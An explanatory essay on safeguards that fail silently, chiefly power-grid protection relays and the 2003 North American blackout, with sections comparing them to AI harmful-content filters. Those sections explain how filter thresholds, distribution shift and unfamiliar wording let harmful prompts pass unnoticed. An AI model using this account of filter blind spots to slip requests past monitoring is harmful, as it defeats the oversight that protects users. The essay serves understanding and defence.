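# Safeguards that fail silently outside their design conditions: power-grid protection and AI filters

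## What does it mean for a safeguard to fail silently?

A safeguard is any device, program or rule that detects a dangerous condition and responds to it. Examples include the relays that disconnect a short-circuited power line and the filters that AI companies place around their models to stop harmful requests. A safeguard's design conditions are the kinds of danger and the surroundings that engineers built, set and tested it for. For a relay, they might be a short circuit on one line, with about the current that nearby power plants could supply when engineers calculated its settings. For a filter, they might be requests in English, worded much like its training examples.

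A safeguard fails silently when it stops protecting the people who rely on it and nothing alerts them. A smoke alarm that chirps when its battery runs low warns the household. If somebody borrows the battery, the alarm looks the same but no longer works, and the household gets no warning. An unfinished repair or a change in the surroundings after the last test can also cause a silent failure, even if nobody attacks the safeguard.

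Power grids are useful for studying this problem because grid companies count how often their protection fails and governments investigate large blackouts. AI filters have a much shorter record, and a harmful request that gets through usually leaves no visible damage to investigate.

### Frequency, voltage and the devices that guard them

The wires of a grid store almost no electricity, so supply has to match demand at every moment. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official account of the 2003 North American blackout, describes how operators use the grid's frequency to check this balance. The current in a grid alternates 60 times a second in North America and 50 in Europe, and this frequency is practically the same everywhere in a connected grid. The frequency rises when power plants produce more than consumers use. When they produce less, the shortfall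 is drawn from the kinetic energy of the spinning generators, which slow down, and the frequency falls.

Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through a line, varies from place to place. Holding it steady takes reactive power, the energy that builds up the electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and the lines themselves. Reactive power travels only short distances when lines are heavily loaded, so one region can run short of it and suffer a voltage collapse even when supply and demand are balanced across the whole grid. Voltage that climbs too high can also break through insulation and cause arcs.

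A relay measures current, voltage or frequency and signals a circuit breaker to open when a set condition is met. Engineers call the resulting disconnection of a line, generator or load a trip. Many relays on transmission lines calculate apparent impedance, which is voltage divided by current. For example, a line that normally runs at 200,000 volts and 500 amperes has an apparent impedance of 400 ohms. A nearby short circuit might lower the voltage to 60,000 volts and raise the current to 3,000 amperes, which gives 20 ohms. A relay set to trip below 40 ohms would then disconnect the line.

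The relay closest to a fault is the primary protection. Backup protection is there in case the primary relay or its breaker fails to act. It may be a duplicate in the same substation or a slower relay farther away, which usually has to disconnect more of the grid to clear the same fault. Load-shedding relays protect the whole grid by automatically disconnecting blocks of consumers to stop a fall in frequency or voltage before everyone loses supply.

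### Three ways to lose protection

The simplest silent failure is a safeguard that isn't running. Technicians open test switches to isolate a relay while they work on it, and sometimes they leave the switches open. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee the North American grid, lists open test switches in its *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) among the "as-left" errors that follow maintenance and construction, along with faulty wiring and settings loaded into the wrong relay. An error of this kind led to a serious case in 2024, when protection failed to trip a generator on the 345-kilovolt network during a fault. The case scored 0.94 on a risk scale with a maximum of 1. An AI filter fails in the same way if a software change routes prompts around it while the model keeps answering.

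A safeguard can also be running and fail to respond. A relay may have power and measure correctly, but the fault never reaches the threshold at which the relay is set to trip. For instance, a power line touching a dry tree may leak too little current to look like a short circuit. The setting may also be wrong because an engineer made a mistake or used an inaccurate model of the grid. Similarly, a filter may give a harmful request a low score because its wording is unfamiliar. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the inputs a filter receives in use and those used to train or calibrate it. The line between this kind of failure and a safeguard that is not running can blur, because a relay with another relay's settings is switched on but may protect no better than one that is off.

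Finally, a safeguard can respond exactly as designed and still not help. On 14 August 2003, the Cleveland area lost its last connections to the rest of the grid and its frequency dropped fast. Load shedding correctly cut off consumers using about 1,300 megawatts, but this was not enough. Other relays, which protect turbines from damage at low frequency, disconnected the power plants that were still running, and consumers using another 434 megawatts lost supply. In Spain and Portugal in 2025, load shedding also worked as designed but did not prevent a blackout.

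This last case counts as a failure under the definition that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues give in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). By their definition, a system fails if it departs from its specification, and it also fails if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was supposed to do. They count the omission of a hazard, or of some feature of the surroundings, as a fault in the specification. Neither tests nor logs reveal such a fault. The device passes its tests because they come from the same specification, and during the disaster its log correctly records that it operated.

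The 2003 blackout also shows how hard it can be to decide whether a response helped. Power surges raised currents and lowered voltages until the measurements resembled short circuits, and relays tripped one healthy line after another. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that these relays operated as they were set to. Their trips broke up the grid and left some areas without enough generation, but they also cut the collapsing region off from the rest of the eastern grid, which stayed up.

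### Why a quiet day gives nothing away

On a day without faults, a relay is supposed to do nothing, and a dead relay does nothing too. NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) puts this at the root of the maintenance problem: relays generally do not demonstrate their performance until a fault calls on them, and that can take a long time. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets the reliability standards for the continent's grids.)

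If a working relay and a dead one are both certain not to trip on a day without a grid fault, that day provides no evidence about which one is installed. A thousand such days provide no evidence either, and the chance that something has broken keeps growing over that time. The long record does show that the relay is not prone to trip for no reason, which is perhaps why it feels so reassuring.

Engineers call defects that collect in this way hidden failures. *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems* (2000), a Virginia Tech thesis, defines a hidden failure as one that remains undetected until another event on the grid uncovers it. Most of the literature applies the term to relays that wrongly disconnect healthy equipment during a nearby disturbance.

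How easily a defect goes unnoticed depends a good deal on the design. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (Barnes, Mate and Tabarez, 2021) compares two ways of linking the relays at the two ends of a line. In one, a relay that detects a fault outside the line signals its partner not to trip, and the channel carries nothing the rest of the time. If the channel breaks, nobody finds out until a fault occurs nearby, the signal doesn't arrive, and the partner trips a healthy line. In the other, each relay transmits a blocking tone continuously and changes it only for a fault on the line itself, so a broken channel is obvious at once because the tone stops.

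Modern digital relays test themselves, but Barnes and colleagues point out that a self-test does not detect errors in the circuits that bring measurements into the relay or in the contacts that send its commands out. It also cannot confirm that the settings are right for the line. People have to check those things, and they sometimes leave a new defect behind when they do.

NERC uses the word misoperation both for protection that fails to act, or acts too slowly, and for protection that acts when it should not. According to NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025), protection systems across North America operated 19,370 times in 2024, and companies reported 1,085 misoperations, or 5.6 for every hundred operations. The misoperation count covers only failures that came to light, so neither number includes a relay that has stopped working but has not yet had a fault to respond to.

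### "Fail-silent" means something else

In dependable computing, the similar-sounding term "fail-silent" describes a desirable property. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a system designed so that any failure stops its output instead of making it erratic. The rest of a computer network can usually cope with a missing message more easily than with a false one, provided it expects regular messages and is set up to react when they stop. In the same vocabulary, a "silent failure" is one in which no output arrives.

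The problem with relays and filters is closer to what the paper calls an unsignaled failure, in which the mechanism that should report a loss of function does not. (Reporting a loss that has not happened is a false alarm.) Stopping all output is a sensible way to fail for a component that normally transmits many times a second, but a bad one for a relay that correctly outputs nothing nearly all year.

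### Acting when needed, and only then

Protection engineers split reliability into dependability, the degree of certainty that a relay will operate when it should, and security, the degree of certainty that it will not operate when it should not. In 2003, New Brunswick's grid had a security problem in this sense. An automatic scheme was meant to disconnect generators if the link to New England failed, but a power surge triggered it while the link was intact, and it unnecessarily disconnected 380 megawatts of generation.

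Reducing missed faults tends to increase needless trips, and vice versa. Suppose a relay misses 1% of the faults it should clear and trips needlessly in 1% of the disturbances it should ignore. If a line has two such relays, either of which can trip it, and their errors are independent, a fault persists only when both miss it. That happens for 0.01% of faults, but needless trips nearly double to 1.99%. If both relays must agree to trip the line, 1.99% of faults persist and needless trips fall to 0.01%. With three relays and a majority vote, both error rates fall to about 0.03%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because duplicate relays can share parts, settings and installers. Barnes and colleagues cite an analysis of one transformer scheme in which two-out-of-three voting cut misoperations by only a factor of three.

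Traditional practice favors dependability, which usually makes sense. A short circuit that stays on the grid can destroy equipment, while a needless trip usually disconnects only one line, and operators run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line or generator. This reasoning is weaker when a fault on one line causes a badly set relay to disconnect a second, because the grid then loses two elements at once, and operators have not necessarily prepared for that.

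The reported figures fit this preference. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* identifies unnecessary trips as by far the largest category of misoperation. WECC, the reliability body for the western grid, counts 53 misoperations in the last quarter of 2025 in its *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026). Only six were failures to trip, or slow trips, during a fault. WECC considers those six more severe because the fault stays on the grid longer than intended and remote protection has to clear it. However, a needless trip is noticed immediately, while a relay that cannot trip is discovered only when a fault occurs or someone tests it. The share of defects now in substations that would prevent a trip could therefore well be larger than six in 53.

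### Scores, thresholds and the outcome nobody sees

An AI filter is a classifier that reads the text going into or out of a model and scores how likely that text is to be harmful, typically from 0 to 1. A probe does the same using the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the text. The operator sets a threshold, and the filter flags or blocks every item that scores at or above it. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, which corresponds to dependability. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, so a low rate corresponds to security. Lowering the threshold usually raises both rates and never reduces either.

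When researchers want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, they usually choose AUROC, the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, then eight of the nine harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.89. A threshold of 0.6 catches two of the three harmful prompts. If all six scores are halved, the AUROC is still 0.89 because the order has not changed, but the same threshold catches nothing. This matters whenever a developer updates a model but keeps the old threshold.

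A filter can fail open, letting through what it should stop, or fail closed, stopping what it should let through. (Electricians use the words the other way round, since an open breaker stops the current.) If a filter crashes, the software around it might pass every prompt unchecked or refuse every prompt. Only refusing every prompt brings complaints, which arrive within minutes.

A filter that works normally has the same asymmetry. Suppose it receives 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and it flags 75% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones.

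| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful prompts | 75 | 25 |
| 9,900 harmless prompts | 99 | 9,801 |

The filter flags 174 prompts. More than half of them are harmless, despite the low false-positive rate, because harmless prompts are far more common. These mistakes are easy to find because a reviewer can read all 174 prompts, and people with a legitimate question complain when the filter refuses them. The 9,801 harmless prompts that pass need no attention.

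Nobody sees the 25 harmful prompts that pass. They are among 9,826 prompts that the filter let through, about one in every 393, and the people who sent them have no reason to complain. A reviewer who read 100 of the passed prompts at random would have little more than a one-in-five chance of finding a harmful one. The company cannot work out the filter's 75% catch rate from its own traffic, because it does not know that 100 of the prompts were harmful. When a relay misses a short circuit, the damage and the backup trips show that something went wrong, though late, whereas a missed prompt may never be discovered.

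Counting flags does not solve this. If the prompts changed over the following months until the filter caught only 25 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 149 harmless ones, the total would again be 174. A chart of flags per day would be flat while missed prompts tripled from 25 to 75. If someone still had the job of reading the flagged prompts, they could notice that the harmful share had fallen from 43% to 14%.

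## How can a relay hide a defect until another line fails?

A relay can carry a defect for years if the defect has no effect until the relay measures something unusual. Many of the examples engineers have studied involve distance relays, the most common protection on transmission lines.

### Measuring distance in ohms

A distance relay sits at one end of a line and divides the voltage there by the current. During a short circuit the answer depends on how much wire lies between the relay and the fault, so the apparent impedance in ohms works as a measure of distance. Suppose a line has an impedance of 40 ohms and leads to a substation where a second line of 50 ohms begins. A reading of 20 ohms then means a fault halfway along the first line, and a reading of 70 ohms means a fault 30 ohms into the second. (In practice, current from other lines shifts these readings somewhat.)

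The relay compares its reading with three zones, which the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force describes in its account of the 2003 blackout. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line, here 32 ohms, and trips without delay. It stops short of the far end because the relay cannot reliably distinguish a fault just inside the end from one just beyond it. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the end, perhaps to 48 ohms, and trips after a brief delay. Zone 3 reaches much farther, say to 100 ohms, and trips after one to two seconds.

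Zone 3 is a backup for the second line's own protection. If that protection works, it clears a fault on the second line in a fraction of a second, so the first relay's reading returns to normal and its timer resets. If that protection fails, zone 3 disconnects the first line to stop it from feeding the fault.

In older relays, the zone 3 contact and the timer contact are wired in series in the circuit that opens the breaker, so both have to close before the line trips. *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems* uses this layout to work out which defects can stay hidden. If the timer contact sticks closed, the line still carries power as before because the zone 3 contact is open. If lightning then causes a short circuit 30 ohms into the second line, the zone 3 contact closes and the first line trips without delay, along with the second. A zone 1 contact that sticks closed trips its line immediately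 because it has no timer in series with it, so the defect is noticed and investigated.

The engineers James Thorp, Arun Phadke, Stanley Horowitz and Surachet Tamronglak developed a theory of such defects in the 1990s. Tamronglak defined a hidden failure as a permanent defect that makes a relay wrongly disconnect equipment as a direct consequence of another switching event. The 1994 Virginia Tech report *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies* lists failed components, inappropriate settings and incorrect external connections as examples.

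Each kind of hidden failure has a region of vulnerability, the part of the grid in which a disturbance will expose it. For the stuck timer, this is the part of zone 3's reach beyond the end of the first line, or 60 ohms of line in the example. Shortening zone 3 from 100 ohms to 70 would cut the region in half, but the relay would no longer back up the far part of the second line. In his dissertation, *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures* (1994), Tamronglak found that the region's size depends largely on the relay's settings. He also proposed a vulnerability index to rank relays, based on how stable the grid remains after disturbances that might occur inside each region. A relay with a small region can still rank high if wrongly disconnecting its line would make the grid unstable.

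Stuck timers are less of a worry today. Barnes and colleagues note that digital relays have no mechanical timers, and that monitoring can catch reversed wiring or a missing measurement but not a wrong setting.

### When heavy load looks like a distant fault

A relay also measures an impedance when a line carries ordinary load. For a three-phase line, this apparent impedance equals the voltage squared divided by the power, including reactive power. For a 345-kilovolt line carrying 1,310 megavolt-amperes, it is 345² / 1,310, or about 91 ohms. If the voltage drops by 10% and consumers keep drawing the same power, the current rises, so the impedance falls by 19%. A heavily loaded line on a weakened grid can therefore produce a reading similar to that of a distant short circuit.

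Relays can partly avoid this confusion because they also measure the angle by which the current lags the voltage. The lag is usually small for load and large for a short circuit on a transmission line. Many distance relays have circular zones that reach farthest at the angles typical of faults. For example, a circle that reaches 100 ohms at 85 degrees reaches only 57 ohms at 30 degrees, but 71 ohms at 40 degrees. A rise in reactive power increases the lag, so it can bring a load inside the zone even if the number of ohms stays the same.

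This happened to the Sammis-Star line in Ohio on 14 August 2003. Three other 345-kilovolt lines in the area had already tripped after touching trees, and the power they had carried was overloading the smaller lines around Cleveland and Akron. At 16:05:55 one of these smaller lines, Dale-West Canton, sagged into a tree and tripped. Sammis-Star tripped two seconds later, about as long as a zone 3 timer waits, although it had no fault.

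The Task Force's figures allow a rough reconstruction of what the relay measured. FirstEnergy, the line's owner, rated it at 1,310 megavolt-amperes. The current had reached 120% of that rating, and the voltage at the Star substation had dropped to 90.8% of normal. At rated load and normal voltage, the apparent impedance measured from Star would have been 91 ohms. It was now 0.908 / 1.20, or 76%, of that, which is about 69 ohms. Reactive power on the line was also almost ten times higher than earlier in the day. The impedance fell inside the relay's zone 3 circle and stayed there until the timer ran out.

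The Task Force found that the relay operated as designed but could no longer distinguish an exceptionally heavy load from a remote three-phase fault. The problem was its setting, which left too little margin between the worst load the line might carry and the faults that zone 3 was meant to detect. People also disagreed about how much load that was. The regional coordinators and a neighboring company gave the line an emergency limit of 1,076 megavolt-amperes, and by that figure the current was 46% too high.

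Nothing in the line's recent history pointed to a problem. A FirstEnergy vice president told investigators that Sammis-Star had had no sustained outages in the previous two and a half years. The setting could do no harm until other lines failed and their power shifted onto this one.

Between 16:06:01 and 16:10:39, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays that engineers had set to behave like zone 3. Some of the Michigan relays reached more than 200% beyond their lines with no intentional delay. The Task Force concluded that these relays greatly sped up and spread the blackout, though they did not cause it. It estimates that without these trips, each overloaded line might have lasted as long as 20 to 30 minutes before it sagged into something. The Dale-West Canton line had lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180% of its normal rating.

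It is harder to say whether anyone would have used the extra time. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed earlier that afternoon, and its operators had shed no load in the 20 minutes after a supervisor warned that they seemed to be losing the system. An automatic scheme might have shed load in time. According to the Task Force, disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have raised the voltage to 95.9% and lowered the current to 101% of the rating. Those values give an impedance of 86 ohms instead of 69. The Task Force concluded that disconnecting this load could have averted the blackout.

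A relay that tripped on load current also started the Northeast blackout of 1965 (Chen, Thorp and Dobson, 2005, *Cascading dynamics and mitigation assessment in power system disturbances*). By 2003 many regions of the United States and Canada had stopped using zone 3 on lines of 230 kilovolts and above.

### A wrong assumption and a typing error in Jutland

Wrong settings can also black out an area even without a fault or unusual load. In *Distance protection in 150/60 kV transformer 60 kV feeders*, Bak, Lind Hansen and Nissen (2018) traced how this happened in Northern Jutland, Denmark, in the last days of 2015.

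The Bredkaer substation connects the local 60-kilovolt grid to the transmission system through two transformers that normally share the load. In summer 2015 the grid company, NordEnergi, had new digital distance relays installed on both, and an outside consultant chose the settings. When both transformers feed a fault, each relay measures half the current and therefore twice the impedance. The consultant therefore set the outermost zone, zone 5, to reach 80 ohms instead of 40 whenever both transformers were running.

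The relay's reach was too long for the load it might see. If one transformer trips, the other has to carry the full load, and its apparent impedance drops by about half. The relay needed a shorter reach to avoid tripping under that load.

The mistake did no harm until the evening of 28 December. Wind farms were sending power into the transmission grid, loading the first transformer to only about a third of its rated current. Its relay measured an impedance of 110.5 ohms at an angle of 45 degrees, or 78 ohms each of resistance and reactance, just inside a zone that extended to 80 ohms of each. The zone had a cut-out to exclude normal load, but the cut-out covered angles only up to 45 degrees, and the wind farms' output was right at that limit. The transformer tripped after 4.5 seconds.

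The second transformer took over the load, and its relay measured 64.5 ohms. The relay was supposed to switch automatically to a 40-ohm zone meant for a transformer running alone, and the measurement was outside that zone. But switching took about five seconds, and the zone 5 timer ran out after four and a half. The second transformer tripped 159 milliseconds before the new settings took effect, and the northern part of the Vendsyssel district lost power.

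NordEnergi did not yet know the cause, but it had reason to distrust the new relays at another substation, Dybvad, because the same consultant had set them on the same principles. It decided to turn off their distance function and rely on each relay's simpler backup function, which responds to high current. The backup takes over when a relay loses its voltage measurement, so the staff disconnected the voltage cables.

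This worked as long as the relays registered the voltage as missing. Early on 30 December, electrical noise in the loose cables probably pushed the measured voltage above the threshold for a missing signal, and the distance function came back on. It needed at least 100 amperes to operate, and by coincidence the current through one transformer had just passed that level. Dividing a tiny voltage by 100 amperes gives an impedance near zero, which a distance relay treats as a short circuit right next to it. The transformer tripped after half a second.

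The current in the other transformer then jumped from 84 to 180 amperes, which activated the distance function in its relay too. This relay also had a typing error. The delay for one of its zones should have been set to infinity, which the software displays as "oo", to disable the zone, but it was set to 0.00 seconds. The second transformer tripped instantly, and the eastern part of Vendsyssel lost power. Staff restored the supply, but the same sequence blacked out the area again less than five hours later.

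Bak and colleagues conclude that the relays at Bredkaer operated exactly as they were set, but that the settings were wrong. The second transformer at each substation fits the theory of hidden failures closely, because the loss of its neighbor exposed its defect. The first trip at Bredkaer fits less well, because a particular mix of load and wind power caused it without any disturbance.

### A dormant defect or any wrong trip?

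Engineers disagree about which of these cases are hidden failures. Tamronglak's definition requires a permanent defect, and his analysis dealt with broken hardware such as contacts stuck open or closed. *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems* adds outdated settings and human error. Thorp and Wang (2001), in *Computer Simulation of Cascading Disturbances in Electric Power Systems*, use the term for the incorrect operations themselves. Barnes and colleagues treat the term as mostly synonymous with misoperation, and also apply it when a relay fails to trip for a fault on its own line and remote backup has to disconnect more of the grid.

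The choice of definition matters because counts of misoperations leave out defects that nothing has exposed yet. For a study of silent failure, the more useful definition is a dormant defect, including a wrong setting. Sammis-Star fits that definition, even though the relay worked as its designers intended.

Phadke and Thorp's *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* (1996) reports that relays were involved "in one way or another" in 75% of the major disturbances that NERC reported from 1984 through 1988. This is the best-known statistic in the field, but it is weak evidence of how often dormant defects contribute to outages. Phadke and Thorp describe a hidden defect exposed by another disturbance as a common scenario within that 75%, but do not give its share. Relays open the breakers in almost any large cascade, so a high overall percentage is expected. The count also dates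 from a time when most relays were electromechanical.

Later figures do not really update the 75% figure. Chen and colleagues, citing NERC's records for 1984 to 1999, write that relays were involved in more than 70% of major disturbances. Barnes and colleagues also cite 70%, but as the share of double outages that relay misoperations cause. The abstract of *Synchrophasor Assisted Vulnerability Assessment of Zone 3 Distance Relays* attributes the 75% to zone 3 relays alone, which the original count does not support. Imai, Novosel and colleagues, writing in *IEEE Power & Energy Magazine* in 2023, still list hidden failures in protection among the events that combine to cause blackouts, but give no percentage.

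### Simulating a cascade

Since nobody knows which relays have hidden defects, researchers who simulate blackouts treat the defects as random. In Chen and colleagues' model, every line that shares an end with a tripped line is exposed, and each exposed line trips wrongly with probability *p*, which has a base value of 0.01. If six lines are exposed, the chance that none of them trips wrongly is 0.99 to the sixth power, or 94.1%, so the chance of at least one wrong trip is about 6%.

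The probability of a wrong trip is higher for an overloaded line. It stays low up to the line's limit, then rises linearly to 100% at 140% of the limit. A line at 120% of its limit, like Sammis-Star, is halfway through that range and has about an even chance of tripping. If one of the six exposed lines is loaded to 120%, the chance of at least one wrong trip rises from 6% to 53%.

After each trip the program recalculates the flows, finds the newly exposed lines and draws again. If a line's relay has a defect, the first exposure will probably reveal it, so Chen and colleagues set *p* to zero for that line afterwards. An earlier version of the model gave the line a new chance of tripping wrongly at every exposure. The change makes the simulated cascade move outward through the grid, as real cascades do.

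Large cascades are a problem for this method because they are so rare. A particular chain of five wrong trips at *p* = 0.01 has a probability of one in ten billion, and a program that simply drew random numbers would need ten billion runs, on average, to produce it once. Importance sampling gets around this. The program raises *p* to 0.5, say, so that the chain turns up in one run out of 32. It then multiplies each occurrence by the ratio of the true probability to the artificial one, (0.01 / 0.5)⁵, or 3.2 in a billion. One thirty-second of that is one in ten billion again, so the estimate is right on average, and a few hundred runs are enough to see the chain several times. (The full calculation makes a similar correction for every exposed line that did not trip.)

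Thorp and Wang found importance sampling wasteful because it generates the same few chains repeatedly to estimate how often they occur. Once the program has followed a chain through, it can calculate the chain's probability directly by multiplying together *p* for each line that tripped wrongly and 1 − *p* for each exposed line that held. They therefore wrote a search that tries to visit each important chain only once. They ran it on 256 processors with a model of New York's grid, and it found 41,053 different blackouts of more than 10 megawatts.

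They used these to calculate a different vulnerability index from Tamronglak's. For each simulated blackout that a relay contributed to, they multiplied the blackout's probability by the load lost, then added these up and divided by the total load on the grid. A relay with a 1% chance of contributing to a 50-megawatt blackout has an expected loss of 0.5 megawatts. One with a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a 10,000-megawatt blackout has an expected loss of 1 megawatt, so it ranks higher even though it is 100 times less likely to contribute to a blackout.

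Thorp and Wang listed the 25 most vulnerable relays in New York and asked which ten a company should replace if it could afford only ten. They found that optimizing the choice gives a better result than replacing the top ten, presumably because relays near the top often take part in the same blackouts, so fixing one reduces the benefit of fixing the next. Phadke and Thorp had proposed a different remedy for the highest-ranked relays: a digital device that supervises each one and must confirm the trip before the line disconnects. This prevents wrong trips but, as usual, leads to more missed faults.

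All of these results depend on *p*, which nobody has measured directly. Chen and colleagues estimate it in two ways. First, they adjust *p* until the simulated blackouts have about the same distribution of sizes as the real ones, which gives roughly 0.01. Second, they calculate it from the western grid's record of about 150 major disturbances in 16 years, which typically involved four or five hidden failures each. If a cascade could begin in any cycle of the alternating current, 60 times a second, the chance of a major disturbance per cycle was about five in a billion. If that is the chance of five hidden failures occurring together, *p* is its fifth root, about 0.02.

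The second estimate is weak because it depends heavily on the assumed number of opportunities. If a cascade could begin only once an hour, the same arithmetic would give a *p* of about 0.25. *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2022) shows how much such a difference matters. With a probability of 65%, many lines tripped immediately after a simulated attack and large loads lost supply, while with 0.2% this did not happen. According to the study, 65% is extremely pessimistic even for the worst-maintained grids.

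Chen and colleagues also tested what would reduce the damage, using a simplified model of the western grid. Lowering *p* on every line made large blackouts rarer, but still much more likely than if outages were independent. Faster control of overloads also helped. The expected loss of load fell by almost 60% when the program rebalanced generation and load after every trip instead of every fourth. In a second test grid, the expected loss rose sharply once lines carried about 79% of their limits on average.

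They present these results as qualitative. Their model keeps the voltage at its normal value everywhere, so it can represent the overload on Sammis-Star but not the low voltage, which accounted for more than a third of the fall in apparent impedance from 91 to 69 ohms. The model also does not represent the timing of events. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) explains that this is a drawback in cascades that last seconds or minutes, because a small change in when one relay operates can change which relays operate next. Its method first checks whether uncertainty about the relays could alter the path of a given cascade. If it could not, one simulation is enough.

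Outage records offer a partial check on this. In *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale*, Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu (2024) grouped connected lines that went out automatically within the same minute. They found 11,836 groups in 19 years of data from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the grid in Washington and Oregon, and 7,362 in 12 years of data from New York. In both places, about 7% of the groups had two or more lines, and the rest were single lines.

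This is close to the 6% from the example with six exposed lines, but the agreement is partly luck. Real lines do not all have six neighbors, and many of the multiple outages had nothing to do with defective relays. Among Bonneville's outages in groups of three or more lines, dispatchers attributed 15% to lightning and 12% to automatic schemes that disconnect lines on purpose. An earthquake caused one of the large groups. If anything, the records suggest that wrong trips by neighboring lines are rarer than *p* = 0.01 implies.

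Outages of many lines within a minute are rare, but considerably more common than the simplest model of independent failures predicts. In that model, each additional line makes a group rarer by the same factor, so the decline gets steeper each time the number of lines doubles. Dobson and colleagues found no such steepening in the records, where each doubling makes a group about 16 times rarer.

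## What happens when the monitor itself stops working?

When the Sammis-Star line tripped at 16:05:57 on 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's control room had been without working alarms for almost two hours. For most of that time the operators did not know the alarms had failed and took the lack of them as a sign that their grid was in good shape.

Nobody can watch every breaker and voltage on a large grid, so operators rely on a computer to do it. The computer collects measurements from the substations and sounds an alarm when a breaker changes position unexpectedly or a voltage or current passes its limit. It also displays the alarm on the operators' screens and records it in a log.

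### How FirstEnergy lost its alarms

FirstEnergy's last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The company's analysis, reported by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, suggests that the alarm program then stalled while processing a single event. It kept running but never finished, and new data piled up until its buffers overflowed. The rest of the computer system still collected valid measurements and sent accurate data to neighboring companies. FirstEnergy's operators could have looked up the state of any line, but nothing prompted them to.

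At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed. A standby server took over automatically, as designed, but it received the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. The standby was meant to cover for a broken computer and couldn't protect against a fault in the software that both computers ran.

With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took as long as 59. Some of the control room's paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement. The Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed the charts.

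FirstEnergy's computer support staff did know about the servers, because each failure automatically paged them. They started repairs without telling the operators. At 15:08 they finished restarting the first server, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. But the alarm program was still frozen. The support staff did not yet know that it had failed, and they did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming in again.

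Bialek, an engineer at the University of Edinburgh, summarizes the investigators' interim findings in *Recent blackouts in US and continental Europe* (2004). The investigators found that FirstEnergy had no procedure for keeping operators continually aware of whether their monitoring tools worked, and none for testing the tools after a repair. The alarm program had failed before, though not in this way. The system dated from 1995, and the company had already decided to replace it.

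### Why the operators trusted the silence

Over the next hour and a half, the three 345-kilovolt lines that touched trees tripped without an alarm. All were carrying less than their emergency ratings.

| Time | Event on the grid | What outside callers told the operators |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | Star-South Canton trips and reconnects | 14:32: a neighboring company asks about the trip |
| 15:05 | Harding-Chamberlin trips at 44% of its rating | 15:19: the neighbor confirms the trip at 14:27 |
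| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper trips at 88% | 15:35 to 15:36: power plants report voltage spikes, and the regional coordinator warns of an overload |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton trips for good at 93% | 15:45: the neighbor reports the trip and further overloads |

The neighbor was American Electric Power (AEP), which owns the other end of the Star-South Canton line. When AEP first called, FirstEnergy's operators had seen nothing at their end. They discussed the call at 14:51 and were uneasy about having no record of the trip, but did not pursue it. When AEP called again, it had confirmation from a relay. The FirstEnergy operator replied that they had received no trouble or alarms and so saw no problem. Because FirstEnergy's alarms had failed silently, AEP then dismissed its own correct data as a "fluke" and went to check its equipment.

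By 15:35 the operators suspected a problem but thought it was on somebody else's system. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant called three times, the last time to say that the plant was close to tripping off. A tree-trimming crew saw a line short-circuit to a tree and reported it, but named the wrong line, which the operators' displays showed was still carrying power. At 15:56 PJM, the coordinator of a neighboring region, warned that the Sammis-Star line was overloaded. FirstEnergy could not confirm this and concluded that AEP must have lost major equipment.

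The first evidence that anyone in the control room suspected the computers is from 15:42, when an operator told the support staff that nothing seemed to be updating. That was 88 minutes after the last alarm. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) puts the delay at more than 90 minutes and holds the operators partly responsible for not recognizing the failure. One operator's log does mention a loss of alarms at 14:14, but the Task Force could not establish whether he wrote this at the time or later.

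The operators' reasoning would have been sound if the alarm system had been working. But unlike a relay, an alarm system on a busy grid normally produces some alarms, so its silence was a clue that it had failed. Nobody at FirstEnergy was responsible for noticing missing alarms. If a control room receives an average of 12 alarms an hour at random times, the chance of half an hour without any is e⁻⁶, or about one in 400, so a silence that long would be strong evidence of a fault.

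The other clues were scattered among several people. One operator worked across the hall from the others, each operator kept a separate handwritten log, and they rarely told each other what callers had reported. Many control rooms have a wall map of the grid that would have shown which lines were out of service, but this one did not.

A second organization, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), should have caught the problem. MISO coordinated reliability for FirstEnergy and other companies. Its main tool was a state estimator, a program that fits the latest measurements to a model of the grid so that other software can test what would happen if another line failed. The estimator normally ran every five minutes. Around midday an analyst turned off the automatic schedule to track down a data error. He corrected the error but forgot to turn the schedule back on before going to lunch.

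MISO discovered this at about 14:40. The program then failed to find a solution because its model still included a line in southern Ohio that had tripped at 14:02. The program was back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began. MISO's alarms registered FirstEnergy's breakers opening, but the operators missed them. The operators had to look up separately which line a breaker belonged to.

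Bialek argues that the deeper cause of the blackout was poor coordination between companies, since individual mistakes will always happen and a well-designed system should survive them. MISO's role partly supports his argument. However, AEP twice gave FirstEnergy correct information, and the operators rejected it because they trusted their alarms more.

### A missing answer recorded as a score

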